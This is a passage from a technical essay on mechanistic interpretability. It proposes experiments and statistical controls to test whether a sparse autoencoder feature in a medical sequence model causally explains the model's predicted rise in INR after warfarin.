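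The researchers propose that formal wording makes the model more cautious about saying "yes", but one of their examples goes from "no" to "yes" when the question becomes more formal. The evidence that the feature carries part of the effect of rewording is stronger than the evidence for their explanation.

### The search for a drug feature and a laboratory result

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have removed a drug feature from a medical model and measured the change in a predicted laboratory result. FlatASCEND comes closest in the outcome it measured, but it targeted features that respond to high INR results.

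*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) applies SAEs to a similar model, a transformer trained on MIMIC-IV, and finds single features that seem to match known clinical syndromes. Its abstract reports that copying activations from one run to another had measurable effects later in the network, in "source-target pairs". The abstract mentions neither a drug feature nor a laboratory outcome. An effect on a later feature also would not show whether the model's prediction changed.

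Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) come closer to a drug feature in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They related features of three models of brain-wave recordings to patients' medication, age, sex and abnormal recordings. They also steered these concepts, but scored the results with probes. A probe can show that an edit changed what the model's internal state represents, but not that it changed a clinical prediction.

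Other clinical work with SAEs has looked for associations in patients. *Glyph* tested 604,185 pairs of a feature and a later disease and found 4,463 significant associations. At a second site with 17,224 patients, 74.3% of these associations replicated. This is good evidence that the features track something relevant to patients' health. It doesn't show whether a model uses them, because the researchers did not remove any feature and measure how a prediction changed.

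### Why an effect is easier to show than a share

The table compares the four main studies on the three claims that someone might make about a feature.

| Study | What the features respond to | Effect on the output | Share of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Medical concepts in notes | Removal made the matching code less likely | Not measured |
| Mu and Chen | Formatting and placeholders | Suppression during training improved some measures | Not measured |
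| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Medical text | Medical features not removed | Not measured |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Formal wording | Removal made answers more consistent | About 45% in selected cases |

To show that a feature has an effect, researchers need to run the model twice on the same input, once with the feature and once without it. Measuring the share of an association that the feature explains also requires changing the input, because the association is the difference that this change makes to the output. The researchers then measure how much the association shrinks when the feature is removed, and divide that reduction by the association's original size. If the association is small to begin with, a minor error in the reduction becomes a large error in the share.

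Sadanandan and Behzadan had a large association to study because they selected cases in which rewording reversed the answer. They could also read the scores for "yes" and "no" directly from the model. The warfarin–INR association is only 0.052 quintiles in the main test, and it comes from randomly sampled futures.

The confidence interval for Feature 3818's share extends 4.7 percentage points on either side of the estimate, and 4.7% of the warfarin–INR association is about 0.0024 quintiles. With 200 patients, the standard error of a ΔDiD could be as high as 0.016, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.031. By a rough calculation, narrowing that to ±0.0024 would take about 33,000 patients, compared with 158 pairs of questions for Feature 3818.

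Reusing the same random draws or reading the INR probabilities directly would reduce this number, perhaps by a lot.

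## What evidence would make the feature a causal mechanism

Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to call part of a network a causal mechanism. Several papers from 2026 propose demanding standards, while others hold that, for many purposes, it is enough to show that changing a feature reliably changes the output. An experiment on Feature 60 that met only the lower standard would take less work, but it would not show whether the feature explains the warfarin–INR association.

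### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu take their standard from econometrics, where researchers who make a causal claim must state its assumptions. They ask interpretability researchers for five things. The right-hand column shows how they apply to Feature 60.

| Requirement | Example for Feature 60 |
|---|---|
| Say whether the claim is causal | "Feature 60 carries part of the warfarin–INR association" |
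| Name the identification strategy, meaning the reason why the evidence reveals a cause | Swapping the feature's activation between two runs on the same record |
| List the assumptions | The swap does not act through a route that the model normally leaves unused |
| Test or stress at least one of them | Edit different parts of the feature's direction separately |
| Say what follows if they fail | The claim shrinks to "changing this direction changes the INR prediction" |

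They argue that researchers often report a good test result instead of stating the assumption that would make it informative. A fall in the predicted INR after an ablation shows the effect of the edit, but concluding that the feature normally raises the prediction requires an assumption about how the edit worked.

For SAEs, Lin and Liu list four assumptions: the SAE recovers the model's own features rather than one of many equally good sets, the features don't break down into smaller ones, each feature stands for a single concept, and together they include everything that matters causally. At least three are open to doubt for FlatASCEND. Most features in the INSPECT version did not recur across training runs, Feature 60 is active on INR results as well as on warfarin, and the SAE misses about a tenth of the variance.

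The audits behind the proposal are weaker than the proposal. None of the ten papers in the first audit had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed them in part, and none included a test that could have refuted an assumption. In the second audit, two coders found no such section in any of 30 papers. However, they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a test result as a substitute for an assumption, depending on how one settles the disagreements.

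Lin and Liu say their position doesn't depend on how common the problem is. That seems right, because a causal claim about Feature 60 would still need its assumptions even if every other paper had stated them perfectly.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. For Feature 60, the estimand could be the fall in the DiD when researchers replace the feature's activation at the warfarin token with its comparator activation. The intervention class would be the set of permitted edits, which might include only swaps between activations that the model produces. The equivalence class contains all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. If a broader anticoagulant feature from another SAE produced the same fall, both features would be in this class, and the experiment would not have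 shown which describes the model better.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with the method behind it. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed. This figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which they treat as potentially causal but many researchers use loosely. Sainsbury and colleagues write that Feature 60 "encodes warfarin use as a clinical concept", which the pilot's rule would probably flag. But they also describe the feature's link to the INR association as correlational, so a reader of the whole paper is unlikely to be misled.

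Hu and colleagues divide the path from a finding to a mechanism into steps. The first, covered earlier, goes from showing that information is represented to showing that it is used. The next goes from causal relevance to causal role, which they illustrate with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbed other circuits, so its effect exaggerated the region's own contribution.

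An ablation of Feature 60 is also a sudden change, to which the last two layers never had a chance to adapt. A lower INR prediction would show that the feature is relevant, but several roles could produce it. Researchers can separate them by working out what each role predicts when they insert the feature after the comparator token:

| Possible role of Feature 60 | Expected effect of inserting it |
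|---|---|
| It signals a recent dose of warfarin | The predicted INR rises slightly at first and more over the next few days |
| It signals the kind of patient who takes warfarin | The predicted INR rises at once and stays about level |
| It signals that an INR test is due | An INR test becomes more likely, but its expected result stays the same |

The last step is to go from the parts' roles to their organisation, meaning how they depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain area that prepares movements in mice. When researchers silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity recovered quickly afterwards. It did not recover before the mouse had to move when they silenced both hemispheres, which shows that either side could restore the other.

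FlatASCEND has 24 attention heads in its last two layers that could copy Feature 60's contribution from the warfarin token to later positions. Blocking them one at a time would show which ones matter, and blocking each of the 276 pairs would show whether some act as backups for others. Both tests are feasible in a network this small.

### The case for a lower bar

Joshi and colleagues also describe a rival, pragmatic view that Nanda and colleagues put forward in 2025. On this view, researchers should pick a practical task that serves their final goal and judge a method by its performance on that task, and they don't need a complete account of the network. Lamsiyah and colleagues partly agree, in that they accept that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if the explanation of how it works is wrong. Guo and colleagues likewise treat the effect of a specified edit as the right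 target when choosing features for steering or ablation.

Suppose a hospital finds that FlatASCEND's INR forecasts after warfarin are too high. If turning down Feature 60 corrects them on new patients and leaves other forecasts intact, the hospital doesn't need to know whether the model ordinarily relies on the feature. Similarly, an auditor who only wants to know how sensitive the forecasts are to the feature just needs to measure the effect of changing it.

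Joshi and colleagues object that success on one task may not carry over to new conditions. They cite edits to language models that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt. The same problem could affect FlatASCEND. When Sainsbury and colleagues applied its MIMIC-IV model to records from 208 other hospitals without retraining it, its perplexity rose from 6.3 to 776. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. Guessing evenly among all 220 tokens would give 220, so the model often gave high probability to the wrong event. A correction that worked well at the first hospital could have unpredictable effects at the others.

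The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Joshi and colleagues accept that different uses need different evidence. Steering may require identifying only the right group of directions, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the right individual direction. If warfarin, heparin and INR monitoring share a small subspace in FlatASCEND, adjusting that subspace might be enough to correct the forecasts, but a successful correction would not show that Feature 60 explains them.

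A reliable effect from editing Feature 60 doesn't show whether the model uses the feature when nobody edits it, or how much of the warfarin–INR association passes through it.

### Fixing the model and the analysis in advance

The missing experiment has to use the 239-token version of FlatASCEND because that version has Feature 60. Researchers would first measure the model's warfarin–INR association by comparing its predicted INR after warfarin with its predictions after heparin and after a specified drug unrelated to clotting. The heparin comparison would show how the model's response to warfarin differs from its response to another anticoagulant, while the other comparison would show its whole response to warfarin. If neither comparison shows a higher predicted INR after warfarin, there is no association for the feature to explain, and the experiment can end.

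Researchers also need to settle the analysis before they see the results. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used one part of the data to develop the methods, a second part to fix the remaining choices, such as which layer to edit, and a third part once, for the final test. Patients could be divided the same way. Without such a split, researchers could easily try several edit strengths and time windows and report only the combination that worked.

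### Removing and inserting the feature

The main test is the removal and insertion described earlier, in which researchers swap Feature 60's activation between the warfarin and comparator runs and leave the rest of the state unchanged. They should make the swap only at the drug token, so that they don't mistake a feature that passes on information about a high INR for one that carries the response to warfarin.

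The published experiments generated new futures for every edit, which was slow and added noise. Researchers could instead generate 20 futures per patient once, half from each arm, and pass the same futures through every edited version of the model. At each position, they would calculate the expected INR quintile from the model's probabilities. With 1,500 patients, each edit would take 30,000 passes through the network, whereas the published experiments needed a separate pass for every token in 40,000 generated futures per arm.

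When futures are fixed, a higher generated INR result cannot raise the next one, so the final comparison should be repeated with freely generated futures. A large difference between the two comparisons would mean that much of the association builds up as the model's earlier outputs affect its later ones.

### Controls for Feature 60

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates what good controls can show. The study labelled each SAE feature in two small language models with the token that most distinctively came next when the feature was active. It then subtracted each feature's contribution and checked whether predictions of that token got worse by more than other predictions did. This happened for 45% of 405 strongly associated features, compared with 0.5% for control features that were active about as often and as strongly but had different labels.

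A strong association was therefore a good lead, but more than half of the features failed the test. Some may have failed because the test missed a real effect. Inserting features where they were normally inactive gave a positive result for 65%, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Feature 60's label comes from the current token, not the next one, so these percentages don't give the probability that it affects INR.

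Even a control with matching geometry can be too easy to beat. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong answer. In three models, this sentence raised the rate at which they chose that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their choice, and Eftekharizadeh examined whether the explanation drew on the expert's supposed opinion.

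In one model, a direction that very accurately predicted which option the sentence had named also changed the explanation's next-word probabilities more than random directions with similar geometry did. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore depended little on the information the direction was supposed to represent.

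Feature 60 needs several kinds of control:

- **Features of similar activation size.** These show how much any edit of this size disturbs the prediction.
- **Other anticoagulant features.** These show whether Feature 60 does anything that a more general feature doesn't.
- **The whole correlated group.** Editing all the features for warfarin, other anticoagulants and INR monitoring together shows whether the model spreads the information among them.
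- **A feature for an unrelated drug.** Researchers would find it by the same procedure that led to Feature 60, which makes it the closest equivalent of the scrambled labels.

The first kind of control is difficult to run because subtracting an inactive feature does nothing, and at most 15 other features can be active at a warfarin token. For most controls, researchers would have to subtract an inactive feature's direction, scaled to the length of Feature 60's contribution. This could create less natural states than removing Feature 60 does, so they should also report results for the few controls that are already active at the token.

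Studies should also report the actual length of every edit. One result in Eftekharizadeh's study, in a fourth model, did pass its control, but the edits being compared differed in length, so it was unclear whether the edit's content or its length was responsible.

Finally, the test needs a positive control to show that it can detect an effect. The simplest is to swap all 384 numbers at the drug token between the two arms. If this barely changes the predicted INR, earlier layers have probably already copied the relevant information to other positions, and a null result for Feature 60 would mean little. Such checks can fail, as in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, where directions chosen for their influence on a token often had the wrong relative effect in the larger of the two models.

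### Why the experiment needs at least 79 control sets

Removing and inserting Feature 60, and then removing and inserting the whole group, makes four main tests. With four chances to find something, a threshold of 5% for each would produce too many false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 4 = 0.0125

With n random control sets, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1 / (n + 1), as explained earlier. To reach the corrected threshold, the experiment needs

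1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.0125, so n + 1 ≥ 80 and n ≥ 79

Each test needs at least 79 sets, but with only 79, it would fail if even one had an effect as large as the target's, because the p-value would be 2/80, or 0.025. With 399 sets, up to four could have effects that large and the test would still pass, because 5/400 is exactly 0.0125. Fixed futures make it practical to use 399 sets.

A one-sided test is reasonable because the hypothesis predicts that removal will lower the INR after warfarin and that insertion will raise it after the comparator. A two-sided test that doubles the p-value would need at least 159 sets.

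Passing the test would show that Feature 60 has an unusually large effect, but that effect could still account for little of the association. The result should therefore include an estimate of the share of the association that Feature 60 accounts for, with a confidence interval.

### Other outcomes, other causes and other SAEs

An edit that lowers the INR prediction can also change other predictions just as much. In tests on a toy network, Bal divided a feature's effect on its target by its average effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means that the target changed about as much as everything else did on average. FlatASCEND's vocabulary covers 30 laboratory tests, so researchers could compare the change in the expected INR quintile with the average change across the other 29 tests.

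Other drug–outcome pairs offer a second check. Feature 60 is probably inactive at a steroid token, so removing it there would have no effect. Researchers would instead have to subtract the contribution it makes when active. If the steroid–glucose association then shrank as much as the warfarin–INR one, that would suggest the subtraction damages the model generally.

Testing other causes of a high INR requires a different edit, because patients with liver disease may have no warfarin token. Here it makes sense to remove Feature 60 wherever it is active. If this weakens the model's association between liver disease and a high INR as much as it weakens the association between warfarin and a high INR, the feature is probably a general signal of high INR.

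All of this concerns one SAE, so researchers should retrain it with perhaps ten random seeds, look for a counterpart of Feature 60 in each, and repeat the removal and insertion. Bal points out that the usual way of matching features ignores sign, so it can pair a feature with its exact opposite. That is harmless for comparing correlations, but inserting the opposite direction would reverse the effect.

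If most runs have no counterpart, the next candidate is the subspace that warfarin-related features share.

### What each result would support

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence that a feature has a role in a model's computation. Co-activation alone is weak evidence. A targeted edit with the predicted effect is moderate evidence, and adding controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative routes makes it stronger. The evidence for Feature 60's role is currently weak on this scale. The table lists what the proposed experiment could add.

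| Result | Strongest claim it would support |
|---|---|
| The 239-token version has no warfarin–INR association | There is nothing for Feature 60 to explain in this model |
| Neither edit beats the controls, and the confidence intervals are wide | A role for Feature 60 is not established |
| The intervals rule out any change of 0.01 quintiles or more, and the positive control works | Editing Feature 60 alone at the drug token has no meaningful effect on the association |
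| Editing the group has an effect, but editing Feature 60 alone does not | Some of the group's features affect the association, and Feature 60 is not needed by itself |
| Only insertion has an effect | Feature 60 can raise the predicted INR, but the model may have a backup or may not normally use this route |
| Only removal has an effect | The association depends on Feature 60 together with other signals of warfarin |
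| Both edits have an effect, but other predictions change just as much | Feature 60 influences the model's predictions in general |
| Both have a specific effect, but other SAEs contain no counterpart | This direction affects the association, but the model's own unit may be a larger subspace |
| Both have a specific effect that recurs across SAEs | Feature 60 is a reliable way to change the association |
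| The same, and tests of the routes show that the effect follows the model's normal computation | Feature 60 carries the measured share of the association in this model, for patients like those tested |

Only the last result would justify calling Feature 60 a causal mechanism of the warfarin–INR association. The second-to-last result would be enough for someone who wanted to correct the forecasts.

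Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed test supports only "not established", because the information may take a route the experiment didn't examine. The third row of the table supports a slightly stronger conclusion, because in that case the researchers would have shown that the test works and that any effect is small. That conclusion still applies only to this feature, at this position, with these edits.

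### From the model to the patient

If Feature 60 passed every test and accounted for 40% of the association, we would understand much better why FlatASCEND predicts a higher INR after warfarin. But this would add nothing to the evidence from trials and pharmacology that warfarin raises INR in people.

FlatASCEND generates higher glucose values after insulin, which shows why explaining the model can't replace evidence from patients. Researchers could run the whole experiment on an insulin feature and find that it carries 40% of this association, with a specific effect that recurs in every SAE. Their explanation of the model would be correct, but it would still be wrong to conclude that insulin raises glucose. The results could look just as convincing for insulin as for warfarin, so we need evidence from outside the model to know which association matches the drug's effect.

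Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world. These hypotheses need independent tests because the model may not make its predictions by the same process that generated its training data.

A feature might raise the INR forecast when warfarin follows a certain antibiotic. The two drugs might interact, the infection itself might raise INR, or ill patients might eat less and take in less vitamin K. Studying the feature could make the hypothesis more precise, perhaps by showing how many days after the antibiotic the forecast rises. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need patient data, such as drug levels and clotting factors, and ideally a controlled study.

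A doctor deciding whether to prescribe warfarin needs to know how this patient's INR would differ with and without it. Sainsbury and colleagues say that their simulated associations "are not causal estimates", and tracing an association to a feature would not make it a causal estimate. Tracing could still show that a forecast is right for the wrong reason, for instance if Feature 60 raised the predicted INR by the full amount within an hour of the first dose.
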